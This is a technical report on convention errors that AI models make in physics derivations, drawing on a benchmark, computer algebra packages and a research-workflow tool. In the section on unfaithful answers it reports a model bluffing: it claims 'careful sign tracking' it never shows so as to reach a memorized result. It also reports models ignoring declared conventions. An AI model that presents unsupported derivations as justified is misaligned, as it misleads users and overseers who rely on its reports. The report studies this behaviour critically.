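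The problem also stated this convention indirectly, giving the transformation and leaving the model to infer the normalization of the charge. A declaration that added "so N takes whole-number values when θ is zero" would have made the rescaling contradict an explicit sentence. That might have prevented the error, but nobody has tried it.

Liu and colleagues mention two similar cases. In one, a model derived the vacuum polarization (the effect of short-lived particle pairs on a photon) in the stated convention and then flipped its sign. In the other, a model replaced the problem's definition with a normalization from a famous 1983 paper on supersymmetric theories. The category also includes cases where a model abandons its own calculation for a remembered formula or value that doesn't apply. These errors may have nothing to do with signs, units or normalization, but Liu and colleagues don't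 separate them from convention errors.

### The share of these errors rises while their rate falls

The higher-scoring half of the models ignored stated conventions less often than the rest, because they failed much less often overall. Such strong-prior errors still made up a larger share of their failures, at 23.4% compared with 13.4% for the rest.

The accuracy table lets us calculate the rate per answer. If the top half consists of the 20 best models, they gave about 75 wrong answers out of 1,500, and the other 19 gave about 464 out of 1,425. Multiplying by the published shares gives the last two columns below, which are this report's calculations, not figures from Liu and colleagues.

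| Error | Share of failures, top half | Share of failures, others | Rate per answer, top half | Rate per answer, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% | 1.2% | 15.4% |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Strong-prior | 23.4% | 13.4% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Instruction following | 31.5% | 20.8% | 1.6% | 6.8% |

(Putting the middle model in the lower half changes the strong-prior rates only slightly, to 1.1% and 4.2%.)

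The rate of strong-prior errors falls by a factor of nearly 4 from the weaker half of the models to the stronger half. Conceptual errors fall by a factor of 13 and calculation errors by nearly 6. As models improve, reverting to a familiar result seems to decline more slowly than misunderstanding the physics. That is plausible, since a model that knows more textbook results has more of them to revert to.

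The evidence for this pattern is weak. The top half made only about 18 strong-prior errors, so chance alone could move the 23.4% by 10 percentage points either way. The errors also aren't independent. In the accuracy table, 15 of the 20 wrong answers from the twelve best models came from the 13 problems on quantum electrodynamics and renormalization (the procedure for removing infinities from a calculation). Nine of the twelve models missed exactly one of the six renormalization problems, quite possibly the same one.

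The labels are another weak point because Opus 5 assigned them, and the human experts checked correctness and faithfulness but not the categories. The published uncertainty of 0.8 percentage points comes from three rounds of labeling, so it measures how consistently Opus 5 repeated its judgments, not whether a physicist would agree with them.

### Convention errors under other labels

The strong-prior count leaves out some convention errors, including one that Liu and colleagues give as an example of a calculation error. In this problem a Higgs field gives mass to a force-carrying particle, and the model has to find the strength ξ² of an interaction that remains at low energy. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, wrote the Higgs field as v + h. In the problem's Lagrangian this gives h a kinetic term of (∂h)², whereas the usual normalization is ½(∂h)². Terra read off the Higgs mass as if the usual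 normalization applied and found a squared mass of 4λ²v² instead of 2λ²v², where λ is another coupling. Its final ξ² was too large by a factor of √2.

This is a clear case of mixing, since Terra applied a rule from one normalization to a field in another. It counts as a calculation error because the judge attributed it to oversight. But a model that uses the wrong normalization from habit, without saying so, writes the same line as one that loses a factor by accident, so the judge has to guess the cause. The strong-prior figure therefore undercounts convention errors by omitting cases like Terra's, but it also overcounts them by including unrelated recalled results. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

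*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) classifies errors differently, with sign mistakes and missing factors under "mathematical" errors and misreadings of the problem under "factual" ones. A departure from a stated convention could fall under either.

An older benchmark did count notation and units separately. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 520 problems in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. The best of the 18 models tested, xAI's Grok 4, solved about 29%, so the results describe a much weaker generation of models. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the errors of the other 17 into eight categories. It found between 0 and 11 notational inconsistencies per model and between 0 and 6 errors of units or dimensions. Together these make up about 2% of all labeled errors (calculated from the published counts). In the conference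 version of the paper, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o's error analysis agreed with human experts on 98% of 300 responses.

The 2% figure is a poor measure of convention errors, because "notational" covers things like wrong subscripts and undefined symbols, while sign errors count as mathematical mistakes. One problem asks for the lifetime of a heavy particle Φ that decays into two identical light particles φ through the interaction −μΦφφ. The vertex factor is −2iμ because the two φ are interchangeable. OpenAI's o3 used −iμ, which is correct when the interaction is written with a 1/2 in front, and got a lifetime four times too long. GPT-4o labeled this a mathematical or logical mistake. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided it by rewriting the interaction with the 1/2 before finding the vertex factor, a step o3 left out.

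### Right answers that the derivation does not support

A model can also depart from its conventions and still reach the right answer. Liu and colleagues call a response unfaithful if its answer is correct but its written derivation doesn't justify it. They again used Opus 5 as the judge and told it to count, among other things, a sign or factor changed without justification to match a known result, and two errors that cancel, such as a wrong sign that a later step undoes. Slips that the model noticed and corrected didn't count.

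Across the 39 models, an average of 7.2% of correct answers were unfaithful. The rates were roughly 20–40% for the Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models.

In one example, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had to find the central charge c, a number that characterizes certain two-dimensional theories, for a pair of fields with a parameter λ. The correct answer is 1 − 3(2λ − 1)². Opus 4.6 wrote an intermediate expression that simplifies to c = 2 for every value of λ. It then referred to "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and, without showing any, gave −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which equals the correct answer. For λ = 2 the formula gives −26, one of the best-known numbers in string theory, so the model had probably memorized the result it needed to reach.

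Kimi K3 made the same mistake with the Noether charge as Opus 4.6 made with the central charge. Each model replaced its derived result with a remembered one, which happened to suit the problem in only one case. The benchmark's accuracy scores therefore count some departures as correct. In the example of the two static sources, a model could mix its signatures, find that a massless scalar makes the sources repel, remember that they should attract, and change the sign. It would get full marks, but on a new problem it would have no known result to check against, and the error would remain.

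The 7.2% is much less certain than the accuracy scores. Opus 5 agreed with the human experts on faithfulness in only 73% of cases, and GPT-5.6 in 67%. A judge that differs from experts on more than a quarter of responses can't measure a rate of 7% precisely. Some of the disagreement may be over which derivations were too short to assess, since the judge had a separate label for those. The general trend, that stronger models are more faithful than weaker ones, is easier to believe than any particular percentage.

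### No trial without stated conventions

In QFT-Bench the problem writer chose the conventions, and the model had to follow them. A model that declares its own conventions has an easier task, at least at first, because it will probably declare the ones it has seen most often and would use by habit. Kimi K3, for example, might well have declared the normalization it ended up using. The task becomes harder when a supervisor, an imported formula or a program requires a less familiar convention, and the benchmark's strong-prior errors are better evidence about that situation.

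The benchmark also did not test models on the same problems with the conventions left out. It therefore measures how often models depart from a stated convention, but not how many errors stating the convention prevented. That comparison would need different grading, because a problem with no stated convention can have several right answers.

Finally, each problem is short, and the convention is in the prompt, close to the work. Even at a rate of 1.2% per result, a research project that chained together 40 such results would have a 38% chance of at least one strong-prior error, assuming the errors were independent. Over a long project, the original statement of the convention may also drop out of the model's context, and no problem in QFT-Bench tests for this.

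## Computer algebra packages: conventions as settings

A computer algebra package can store a convention as a setting outside the model's text, so the convention isn't lost when the context grows long. Once a value is chosen, the package uses it in every calculation the setting covers. Packages differ in which conventions they offer as settings, in their default values, and in how they treat a formula that doesn't match the setting.

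### One Gaussian, four answers

Wolfram Language, the programming language of Mathematica, has an option called FourierParameters that consists of two numbers, a and b. MathWorld, Wolfram's mathematics encyclopedia, gives the general formulas for the transform and its inverse:

F(ω) = √(|b|/(2π)^(1−a)) ∫ f(t) e^(ibωt) dt

f(t) = √(|b|/(2π)^(1+a)) ∫ F(ω) e^(−ibωt) dω

The number a determines how the factors of 2π are split between the two integrals. The number b sets the sign of the exponent and determines whether a 2π appears in it. The two prefactors multiply to |b|/2π, the value required for the inverse to recover the original function, so any a and nonzero b are consistent as long as both transforms use the same pair.

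Wolfram Research's *FourierTransform* lists the defaults as a = 0 and b = 1. In *Fourier transforms in Mathematica*, Cook (2021) applies these defaults to the bell curve exp(−x²/2) and gets exp(−ω²/2), which is about 0.607 at ω = 1.

SymPy's fourier_transform has no equivalent of FourierParameters. It takes a formula, two variables and optional hints, and it computes ∫ f(x) e^(−2πikx) dx. GeeksforGeeks' *sympy.integrals.transforms.fourier_transform() in python* shows its output for exp(−x²), which is √π e^(−π²k²). This matches the integral, although the opposite sign in the exponent would give the same result because exp(−x²) is symmetric. For exp(−x²/2), the integral gives √(2π) e^(−2π²k²), which at k = 1 is about 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, or 90 million times smaller than Wolfram's value.

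The symbolic package for Octave, a free program for numerical work, relies on SymPy but uses yet another convention. Octave's *Method on @sym* defines the Fourier transform with e^(−iωx) and no prefactor, so the bell curve gives 1.52.

| Convention | Transform of exp(−x²/2) | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfram {0, 1} (default) | e^(−ω²/2) | 0.607 |
| Wolfram {1, −1}; Octave | √(2π) e^(−ω²/2) | 1.52 |
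| Wolfram {−1, 1} | e^(−ω²/2)/√(2π) | 0.242 |
| Wolfram {0, −2π}; SymPy | √(2π) e^(−2π²ω²) | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

All four answers are correct. The huge gap arises because SymPy's variable counts cycles, while the variable in the first three rows counts radians. One cycle is 2π radians, so SymPy's value at 1 corresponds to Wolfram's value at 2π. To convert SymPy's formula to Wolfram's default, replace k with ω/2π and divide by √(2π):

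√(2π) e^(−2π²(ω/2π)²) / √(2π) = e^(−ω²/2)

SymPy's formula gives 1.52 at k = 1/(2π), and dividing by 2.507 gives 0.607. For a function that isn't symmetric, ω must also change sign, because the two exponents have opposite signs. A user can avoid the conversion by setting Wolfram Language's parameters to {0, −2π}.

Suppose a model transforms exp(−x²/2) in SymPy, then applies Wolfram's inverse transform with the default setting. Instead of the original curve, it gets e^(−x²/(8π²))/√(2π), which is 2π times too wide and 40% of the correct height. At x = 5 the result is 0.29 when it should be about 4 millionths. Using Wolfram's transform and then SymPy's inverse makes the curve 2π times too narrow and 2.5 times too high. Either mistake still produces a smooth bell curve, so the answer looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how wide it should be.

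Spot checks can miss this mistake if they fall near an argument of 0.22, where the two transforms cross at about 0.98. A round trip within one program can't detect it either, because it always recovers the original function. A reliable test has to transform a known function in one program, invert the result in the other, and compare the output with the original. Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software needed the same kind of test.

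The same mismatch can occur inside one program. Wolfram Research's *FourierParameters* (1999) warns under "Possible Issues" that the forward and inverse transforms need the same values. The option applies only to the call that includes it, and the output is an ordinary formula with no record of a and b, so the inverse has nothing to compare its own setting with. (StringQFT, a later example, also passes a convention with each calculation.)

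A convention's name is not a reliable substitute for its parameter values. The FourierParameters page, which also covers discrete transforms, calls {1, −1} "signal processing". The FourierTransform page calls the same pair "systems engineering/mathematics", and in 2024 Wolfram Research used "signal processing" there for {0, −2π}. The bell curve's transform at 1 is 1.52 with {1, −1} and 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ with {0, −2π}.

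The label "physics" can also mislead, because Wolfram Research attaches it to the default. The declaration for the two static sources puts the whole factor of 1/(2π)³ in the momentum integral, which corresponds to {1, −1}. A model that inverts with the "physics" default instead gets a potential 15.7 times too large, as in the earlier example. A declaration should therefore include the full integral or the values of a and b.

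### Signs in FeynCalc, FORM and xAct

FeynCalc is a Mathematica package for calculations with Feynman diagrams. Many of these use the Dirac matrices γ⁰ to γ³, which describe spin-1/2 particles, and a fifth matrix, γ5 = iγ⁰γ¹γ²γ³, which separates left-handed from right-handed particles. Probabilities are calculated from traces of products of these matrices. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries.

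The trace of four Dirac matrices and γ5 is proportional to the Levi-Civita tensor ε. This tensor is zero if two of its indices are equal, and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on their order. Some physicists set ε⁰¹²³ to +1 and others to −1. The trace of γ⁰γ¹γ²γ³γ5 is −4i either way, so the general formula is −4iε if ε⁰¹²³ = +1 and +4iε if ε⁰¹²³ = −1. FeynCalc keeps the sign in a global variable, `$LeviCivitaSign`, whose default gives −4iε. Matchete, a package for deriving low-energy theories, publishes the same formula in its list of conventions.

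FORM, which Jos Vermaseren began in 1984 for very large formulas in particle physics, uses a different Levi-Civita symbol. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, notes that FORM gives +24 when it multiplies the symbol by itself and sums over all the indices. With a real ε in spacetime the answer is −24, because lowering the four indices reverses the sign. To see the effect, multiply two traces of this kind and sum over their indices. The result has to be 384 in every convention:

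- with a real ε, each trace has the factor −4i, and (−4i)² × (−24) = 384;
- with FORM's symbol, each trace needs a factor of 4 without the i, and 4² × 24 = 384;
- with the textbook's −4i in front of FORM's symbol, (−4i)² × 24 = −384.

The mixed version has the right magnitude but the wrong sign. A model makes this mistake if it copies the trace from a textbook instead of computing it in FORM.

FORM leaves the metric signature to the user. In one of Chargeishvili's examples, a short program takes the trace of two Dirac matrices contracted with vectors k and l and prints 4*k.l, which is the same in both signatures. The signature enters only when the user writes a line replacing k.k with m² or −m², and FORM carries out either replacement.

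Another setting in FeynCalc determines how it handles γ5 outside four dimensions. To control infinities, theorists often calculate in D dimensions and return to four at the end. According to FeynCalc's *Treatment of gamma5 in D dimensions*, they then have to give up one of two properties. Either γ5 no longer changes sign when it moves past another Dirac matrix, or moving a matrix from the end of a product to the front can change the trace.

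FeynCalc has three schemes for handling γ5, and a user picks one with a single command. According to FeynCalc's *FCSetDiracGammaScheme*, the default keeps the change of sign when γ5 is swapped with another Dirac matrix. Traces with an odd number of γ5 matrices are then ambiguous, and FeynCalc leaves them unevaluated. This is sensible because an unevaluated trace shows that the model must make a choice, whereas a plausible formula would hide the ambiguity.

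Theorists often combine FeynCalc with FeynArts, which generates Feynman diagrams. *Guide to FeynCalc* (Shtabovenko, Mertig and Orellana, 2023) has a separate section on the sign conventions of FeynArts, so even packages that people routinely use together need a conversion guide.

For general relativity, many physicists use xAct, a collection of Mathematica packages for tensors. It has global settings for the signs of the Riemann and Ricci tensors, which describe the curvature of spacetime. Reversing the sign of the Riemann tensor changes the curvature of a sphere of radius r from 2/r² to −2/r², so users have to convert a formula from a paper with the opposite sign before entering it.

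A user defining a metric in xAct can specify just the sign of its determinant. The determinant of a diagonal metric is the product of its diagonal entries, which is negative for both (+,−,−,−) and (−,+,+,+), so its sign doesn't record which of these signatures the derivation uses.

### Recording, governing and stopping

Conventions in software can have three levels of force. At the weakest level, someone has written the convention down but the program never reads it. Examples are Matchete's web page, for anyone who copies its formulas elsewhere, and a comment at the top of a FORM program stating a mostly-minus metric. Like the orbiter's interface specification, the comment helps only if somebody checks the calculation against it.

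FeynCalc's γ5 scheme setting is stronger because it governs every trace the program takes after the user sets it, so a model can't accidentally switch schemes partway through. But the guarantee covers only operations inside the program. FeynCalc's stated responsibility is to keep the algebra "consistent within the chosen scheme". If a model enters a correction term from a paper that used another scheme, FeynCalc will process that term consistently and give the wrong total.

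The strongest form of enforcement stops the calculation. Pint, a Python library that attaches units to numbers, raises an error if a program tries to add meters to seconds. It allows adding meters to feet because it can convert between them. If the navigators had received the orbiter's impulse as a Pint quantity of 2.25 pound-force seconds, converting it to newton-seconds would have given about 10. But the file contained numbers without units, and Pint would not have raised an error if a program had read them as newton-seconds.

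Like dimensional analysis, Pint can't detect a wrong sign or a wrong factor of 2π or 4π. The radian doesn't help with Fourier transforms because it is a pure number in SI, which gives radians per meter and cycles per meter the same dimension.

A program could extend Pint's idea by attaching a signature or a Fourier convention to every formula and refusing to combine formulas whose labels differ. None of the packages discussed here does this for formulas a user types in. Even if one did, the model would have to attach the right label when it copied a formula from a paper.

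### fieldsmith and a Lagrangian from the wrong book

*fieldsmith* (Mirkov, 2026) is a Python library that works out the consequences of a Lagrangian in classical field theory. The user types the Lagrangian in LaTeX. The library expands it into components, derives the field equations with SymPy, and can then find conserved currents, energies, particle masses and the relation between a wave's frequency and its wavelength. Mirkov designed it for teaching, but it would be an easy tool to give AI models because they write LaTeX fluently.

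Mirkov lists the library's conventions in an appendix. It provides switches for two of those that most often cause trouble.

| Convention | Value in fieldsmith | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Metric signature | (+,−,−,−) | Yes |
| Sign of the Levi-Civita tensor | ε⁰¹²³ = +1 | Yes |
| Units | ħ = c = 1 | None listed |
| Covariant derivative (how a force field acts on matter) | ∂ − igAT | None listed |
| Generators of SU(N) | Trace of a generator squared is 1/2 | None listed |
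| Sign of the Riemann tensor | As in the textbook *Gravitation* | None listed |
| Electric and magnetic fields | Opposite in sign to the usual textbook fields | None listed |

The last row does not matter for energies, which depend on the squares of the fields. But the charge Q in the QFT-Bench problem that Kimi K3 got wrong is linear in the electric field, so it would change sign if a model took the field from fieldsmith and the definition of Q from a textbook.

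Matchete writes the covariant derivative as ∂ − iAT, without the coupling g, so its field A is g times the field in fieldsmith. A formula for A copied from one package to the other without conversion is wrong by a factor of g.

Even when the setting is correct, a Lagrangian taken from a book with the other signature can give wrong results. For a free scalar field in the mostly-minus convention, the Lagrangian is ½∂φ∂φ − ½m²φ², and fieldsmith derives ω² = k² + m², the correct relation for a particle of mass m. In the mostly-plus convention, the same theory has the Lagrangian −½∂φ∂φ − ½m²φ². If an AI model enters this Lagrangian while the setting is mostly minus, the result is ω² = k² − m². Waves with k smaller than m then have an imaginary frequency, and some of them grow exponentially.

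The library accepts the second formula because it is a valid mostly-minus Lagrangian, though for a different and unstable theory that some physicists might want to study. The symbols ∂, φ and m look the same in both books, and the setting only determines how the program combines them. It can't be used to detect which book's convention the model was following. The same applies to a Feynman rule typed into FORM or FeynCalc.

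As with the two static sources, the error is hardest to see when the mass is zero. Both Lagrangians then give the same free-field equation, up to an overall sign. The wrong Lagrangian still gives the field negative energy, and with a source added, it would turn attraction into repulsion. By default, the library's function for grading students' field equations ignores overall factors, including signs, so it would accept the equation from either Lagrangian.

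Structural checks can miss the mistake too. The Lagrangian of a massive vector field is −¼FF + ½m²AA in mostly-minus signature and −¼FF − ½m²AA in mostly-plus. The first term is the same in both because it uses the metric twice. Mirkov's library correctly counts three degrees of freedom for this field. It would also count three if the mass term had the wrong sign, because the count depends on whether there is a mass term, not on its sign.

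Normalization errors get through in the same way. The user enters a matter field's hypercharge as a number. The Higgs field's hypercharge is 1/2 in the convention that fits fieldsmith's covariant derivative, but 1 in books that double all hypercharges. Entering 1 doubles the Higgs field's coupling to one of the force fields. The calculated photon is still massless and the W boson's mass is still 80 GeV, but the Z boson's mass comes out at about 118 GeV, and the user can detect the error only by comparing this with the measured 91 GeV. (These figures assume couplings that would reproduce the measured masses with a hypercharge of 1/2.)

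Some mixtures of conventions do fail a test. A Lagrangian is gauge invariant if it stays the same under a certain combined change of the force fields and matter fields. The library's rule for this change matches its own covariant derivative, ∂ − igAT. If a model copies the sign from another book and writes the derivative by hand as ∂ + igAT, the Lagrangian is no longer invariant and fieldsmith returns the leftover terms. Mirkov's test suite includes a wrong sign of this kind.

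The check works because two parts of the calculation depend on the same sign. It wouldn't detect the mostly-plus Lagrangian, because both versions of that Lagrangian are gauge invariant.

Mirkov acknowledges several limits of the library. It handles only classical fields, so it doesn't compute scattering amplitudes. Its component method becomes impractically slow for SU(4) and larger symmetry groups. It can treat gravity as a fixed background but not as a field with its own equations. The part that counts vibrations rejects Lagrangians with higher time derivatives, and Mirkov prefers this explicit refusal to a wrong answer.

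The LaTeX input adds some conventions of its own, and a model could easily break them:

- a derivative acts on the next item only, so ∂φ² means the derivative of φ²;
- the letter g is the metric if it has indices and a coupling constant if it has none;
- spacetime components count from 0, but the components of a force field's symmetry group count from 1;
- the parser silently drops some commands, including \text.

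If someone writes the product A_μ A_μ with both indices down, the library raises one of them automatically. Mirkov admits that this "hides typographical errors" and offers a strict mode that reports an error instead. A supervisor should switch strict mode on for a model, because a misplaced index is sometimes the first sign of a carelessly copied formula. Strict mode doesn't detect Lagrangians typed in the wrong convention, and the published limitations don't mention them.

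Mirkov found similar bugs while developing the library. One was a wrong sign convention in the Higgs potential. Another was a symmetry test in two examples that could never fail, because it compared an expression with itself. The library now has 71 automated tests, several of which check that it rejects wrong input. A team that writes its own convention checker should also test it on wrong input, because a checker that accepts everything gives the same result as a working checker does on a correct derivation.

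### How often models write correct FORM programs

A setting is useful to a model only if the model can operate the program. Chargeishvili tested whether models can operate FORM, using 840 tasks with one attempt at each. The test covered seven open models, ranging from 8 billion to 756 billion parameters, and FORM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Chargeishvili trained on 4,633 examples. It did not include proprietary models such as GPT and Claude, so the results don't show what the best systems can do.

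Without documentation, none of the untrained models that Chargeishvili tested produced a working FORM program for any of 100 plain-English instructions. Very little FORM code exists on the internet for a model to learn from. Chargeishvili then gave the larger models the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide, which helped a lot. For two of the test sets, the table shows the percentage of programs that ran and the percentage that produced the reference result. The second percentage covers only tasks whose reference program prints a result to compare.

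| Model | Instructions: ran | Instructions: matched | Tutorial: ran | Tutorial: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORM-8B | 83.0% | 18.0% | 43.2% | 14.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.0% | 5.6% | 54.5% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55.0% | 5.6% | 31.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 48.0% | 3.4% | 25.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.0% | 3.4% | 20.5% | 9.8% |

The fact that a program runs is weak evidence that its answer is correct. On the tutorial tasks, 24 of GLM-5.3's programs ran, but only 8 gave the right result. In one example, FORM-8B had to sum the powers of x from x¹ to x⁵, and its program ran without an error message but printed x⁵ because each pass through the loop overwrote the previous sum.

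The low matching rates on the instructions exaggerate the failures. Chargeishvili went through those tasks by hand and found that many don't determine a unique answer. One reference multiplies the result by a symbol that the instruction never mentions, and another instruction asks for "a specific term" without naming it. FORM-8B may also have picked up the arbitrary choices of the references, since the same kind of pipeline produced its training data. On 664 tasks that specified everything, FORM-8B matched 97.7% of the outputs and GLM-5.2 matched 75.5%. Part of the difference between the test sets is therefore missing information, which is also what makes an undeclared convention a problem. (The sets differ in difficulty as well, so the comparison can't isolate this effect.)

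The matching test is well designed. FORM subtracts the model's result from the reference and checks whether the difference is zero, so differences in term order or factorization don't matter. SymPy's comparison in QFT-Bench had the same aim but rejected many correct answers. Answers to the FORM tasks are easier to compare because each task requires a particular expression in FORM's notation.

Running the program would not reveal a wrong convention, because every mixture described above, from the −384 to a misplaced m², is a valid calculation that finishes without an error. Subtracting the reference would catch a wrong sign or factor in the output but, like the SymPy check in QFT-Bench, couldn't distinguish an error from the consistent use of another convention. The test also ignores extra results, so a program that printed its answer in both conventions would pass.

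A third test set, with 32 harder tasks, comes closer to testing declared conventions. A language model grades the programs against a list of requirements, which can include the correct sign of the Levi-Civita tensor. The grader's instructions give FORM's value of +24 for the tensor contracted with itself, so the grader can penalize a program that assumes −24. This checks whether the program follows FORM's own convention, but none of the tests gives a model a declared convention, such as a metric signature for a whole derivation, and checks that the program obeys it.

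For tasks like the trace that prints 4*k.l, such a test couldn't fail, since the output is the same in both signatures. The test would have to include the line where the model replaces k.k with m² or −m². FORM accepts whatever the model writes there, so a supervisor who wants to enforce the signature can't let the model write that line. Diagrammatica similarly generates FeynCalc code automatically from a restricted input.

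## Get Physics Done: conventions fixed for a whole research project

A setting in a computer algebra package covers only algebra done in that package. A research project also includes derivations in text, numerical code and a draft paper, and a model may work on them for weeks in dozens of sessions. Each new session starts with no memory of the earlier ones except what the model reads from files. Several agents may also work at once. (*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) defines an agent as a reasoning model in a loop that thinks, calls a tool, observes the result and thinks again.) If one agent derives a propagator in the mostly-minus signature and another later uses it in a mostly-plus calculation, the final result is wrong even though each agent kept to its own convention.

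Get Physics Done (GPD) is free software designed to prevent this with a convention lock, a stored record of declared conventions that every later step of a project is supposed to follow. Both the case for such a record and the main reason to doubt that it is enough come from a physicist who organized a long project by hand.

### Schwartz's two weeks with Claude

In *vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard professor who wrote a textbook on quantum field theory, describes how he supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. He limited himself to text prompts and did not edit the files or paste in his own calculations. The work took more than 110 drafts. He estimates it would have taken him three to five months without AI.

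Schwartz expected Claude to lose track of a long project, so he began with a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote the result of each task to a separate file, summarized each stage, and read its previous summary before continuing. In the second stage it crashed mid-task and lost its context, the kind of accident that written files guard against.

Claude did not consistently follow the conventions recorded in the files. Schwartz's list of what Claude is bad at begins with "Maintaining conventions". He writes that when the conventions were non-standard, it "constantly reverts to textbook defaults", even if he forced it to write them down and stick with them. This is the same behavior as the strong-prior errors in QFT-Bench, and the most direct evidence that a written declaration isn't enough. But Schwartz gives no example and no count, and Opus 4.5 is several releases old. Newer Claude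 models score near the top of QFT-Bench, though on problems far shorter than his.

Other episodes in Schwartz's account show that later work can depart from a stored record. When Claude checked its draft against its task files, it often found formulas that didn't match its notes. The paper's central formula was wrong because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice the error right away and needed hours to confirm it.

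One mistake did involve a named convention. When theorists calculate in D dimensions, an infinity appears as a term 1/ε, accompanied by the constants ln 4π and −0.577. The MS-bar scheme subtracts these constants along with the infinity, while the older MS scheme subtracts only the infinity. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work, but none of the three seemed to know how to use MS-bar correctly, and they couldn't get rid of a stray ln 4π, about 2.5. Agreement among three models from different companies therefore didn't prove that the convention was right.

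### Two conventions in the finished paper

The calculation concerns the C-parameter, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how the debris of an electron-positron collision spreads out. Three particles can't raise it above 3/4. Just above that value, the usual approximation produces logarithms that grow without limit, and the project's aim was to add them up properly. The result, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), writes these logarithms in two variables. The introduction uses the plain distance C − 3/4, here called x, and the summary of results uses c = (8/3)x. In the second variable, and apart from an overall factor, the terms are

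K ln²c + B ln c,

where K is 17/3 and B is about 7.8 if there are five kinds of light quark. Since ln c = ln x + ln(8/3), squaring it produces an extra term 2 ln(8/3) ln x. The coefficient of ln x is therefore B + 2K ln(8/3), or about 18.9.

Schwartz has the correct coefficient in both places. But if a later agent multiplied the 18.9 from the introduction by ln c, it would get 5.8 instead of 46 at C = 0.76. Dimensional analysis wouldn't reveal the error, because both variables are pure numbers. A general list of conventions wouldn't help either, because this choice is specific to this project. Somebody would have to add it to the record.

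The second convention is declared incorrectly. At C = 3/4, three particles fly apart at 120° in a plane, which the paper calls the xz-plane. But the momenta it lists, read in the usual order of energy, x, y and z, have no x component, so they lie in the yz-plane. The definition of the jet function (the factor for particles that fly close together) also takes x as the direction out of the plane. The formulas agree with one another, and only the declared plane is wrong. The error does no harm in the paper, but an agent that trusted the declaration would measure radiation along the wrong axis.

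### From questions to a lock

Physical Superintelligence released Get Physics Done (GPD) in 2026. According to the company's *Get Physics Done*, GPD runs inside coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex and adds commands for physics research. Its structure resembles Schwartz's. It divides a project into phases, phases into plans, and plans into tasks, and keeps the results in files. Plans that don't depend on each other can run in parallel. Agents working at the same time can't learn each other's conventions from finished results, so the conventions have to be set before they start.

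GPD starts a new project by asking the user about scope, assumptions, notation and how to verify the results. In the company's worked example, the user wants to bound numbers called operator dimensions in a theory of a three-dimensional magnet, and GPD asks about conventions and the required precision. Papers that calculate such bounds normalize the method's basic functions differently, for instance by a factor of (−1/2)^ℓ for spin ℓ, and the choice changes the interaction strengths they report. For a folder with earlier work, the command `map-research` has a model read the material and describe the conventions already in use, so the lock depends on the model's reading.

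Physical Superintelligence states that GPD locks conventions for up to 18 fields of physics across a project. The defaults cover choices such as the metric signature, Fourier convention, natural units and gauge. They are the standard choices in each field, so a model that follows them mostly does what it would have done without the lock. If Schwartz's experience is typical, the lock is seriously tested only when a user overrides a default.

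GPD keeps a project's state in both a text file for people and a JSON file for programs, but the company's published guide doesn't specify which file holds the lock or how each agent receives it. The two copies can disagree for a while, because the command list in an earlier edition of Physical Superintelligence's *Get Physics Done* includes `sync-state`, which reconciles them after someone edits one by hand or a file becomes corrupt. Another command moves historical entries out of the text file to keep it under 150 lines. A convention set on the first day is among a project's oldest entries, so a supervisor would be wise to check that it is still there.

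None of the 61 commands on that list is described as changing a locked convention. An agent called the notation coordinator is responsible for GPD's conventions, so a change presumably goes through a model. A user who changes the signature in phase 5 also has to deal with phases 1 to 4, which used the old one. The command `revise-phase` can replace a finished phase with a new one, and `decisions` shows the log of earlier decisions, which may include the reason for the old convention.

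"Lock" may therefore be too strong a word. Coding agents can normally edit the files in a project folder, so a line there stays fixed only if a program blocks the edit or someone notices it.

### Checks by programs and checks by models

A user types some GPD commands in an ordinary terminal and others inside the coding agent. The terminal commands are programs, while the others appear to be mostly written instructions that a model carries out, perhaps with help from programs. A list of changed files in GPD's public repository supports this reading, since the commands and agents are text documents and the fixed checks are Python code.

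| Command | What it examines | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| `gpd validate consistency` | Consistency across phases, and the health of the project's files | A program |
| `validate-conventions` | Consistency of conventions across all phases | Probably a model, perhaps with programs |
| `regression-check` | Convention conflicts in the summaries and verification records of finished phases | Probably a model, perhaps with programs |
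| `verify-work` | Dimensions, limiting cases, symmetries, conservation laws and numerical stability | Probably a model, perhaps with programs |

A model that checks another model's work may have the same habits. If both were trained on far more mostly-minus textbooks than mostly-plus ones, the checker may accept the formula that the writer reverted to. Three models missed the stray log(4π) in this way. A program that compares two recorded values doesn't have this weakness. If phase 3 recorded "mostly plus" while the lock contains "mostly minus", it will report the mismatch on every run. However, it can compare only values recorded in a form it can read, and a sign deep inside a derivation usually isn't recorded that way.

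The scope of `regression-check` narrowed between versions of Physical Superintelligence's *Get Physics Done* (GPD). In version 1.1.0, it was meant to re-verify everything that GPD had verified before. The later description calls it a "scan-only audit" of summaries and verification records. In the example of the two static sources, a derivation might declare (+,−,−,−), substitute p² = +k², and find that a massless scalar makes the sources repel. Its summary would give the declared metric and the potential +g²/(4πr), neither of which conflicts with the lock or with another phase. The substitution is what departs from the declared metric, and it appears in the derivation, which an audit of the summaries doesn't cover.

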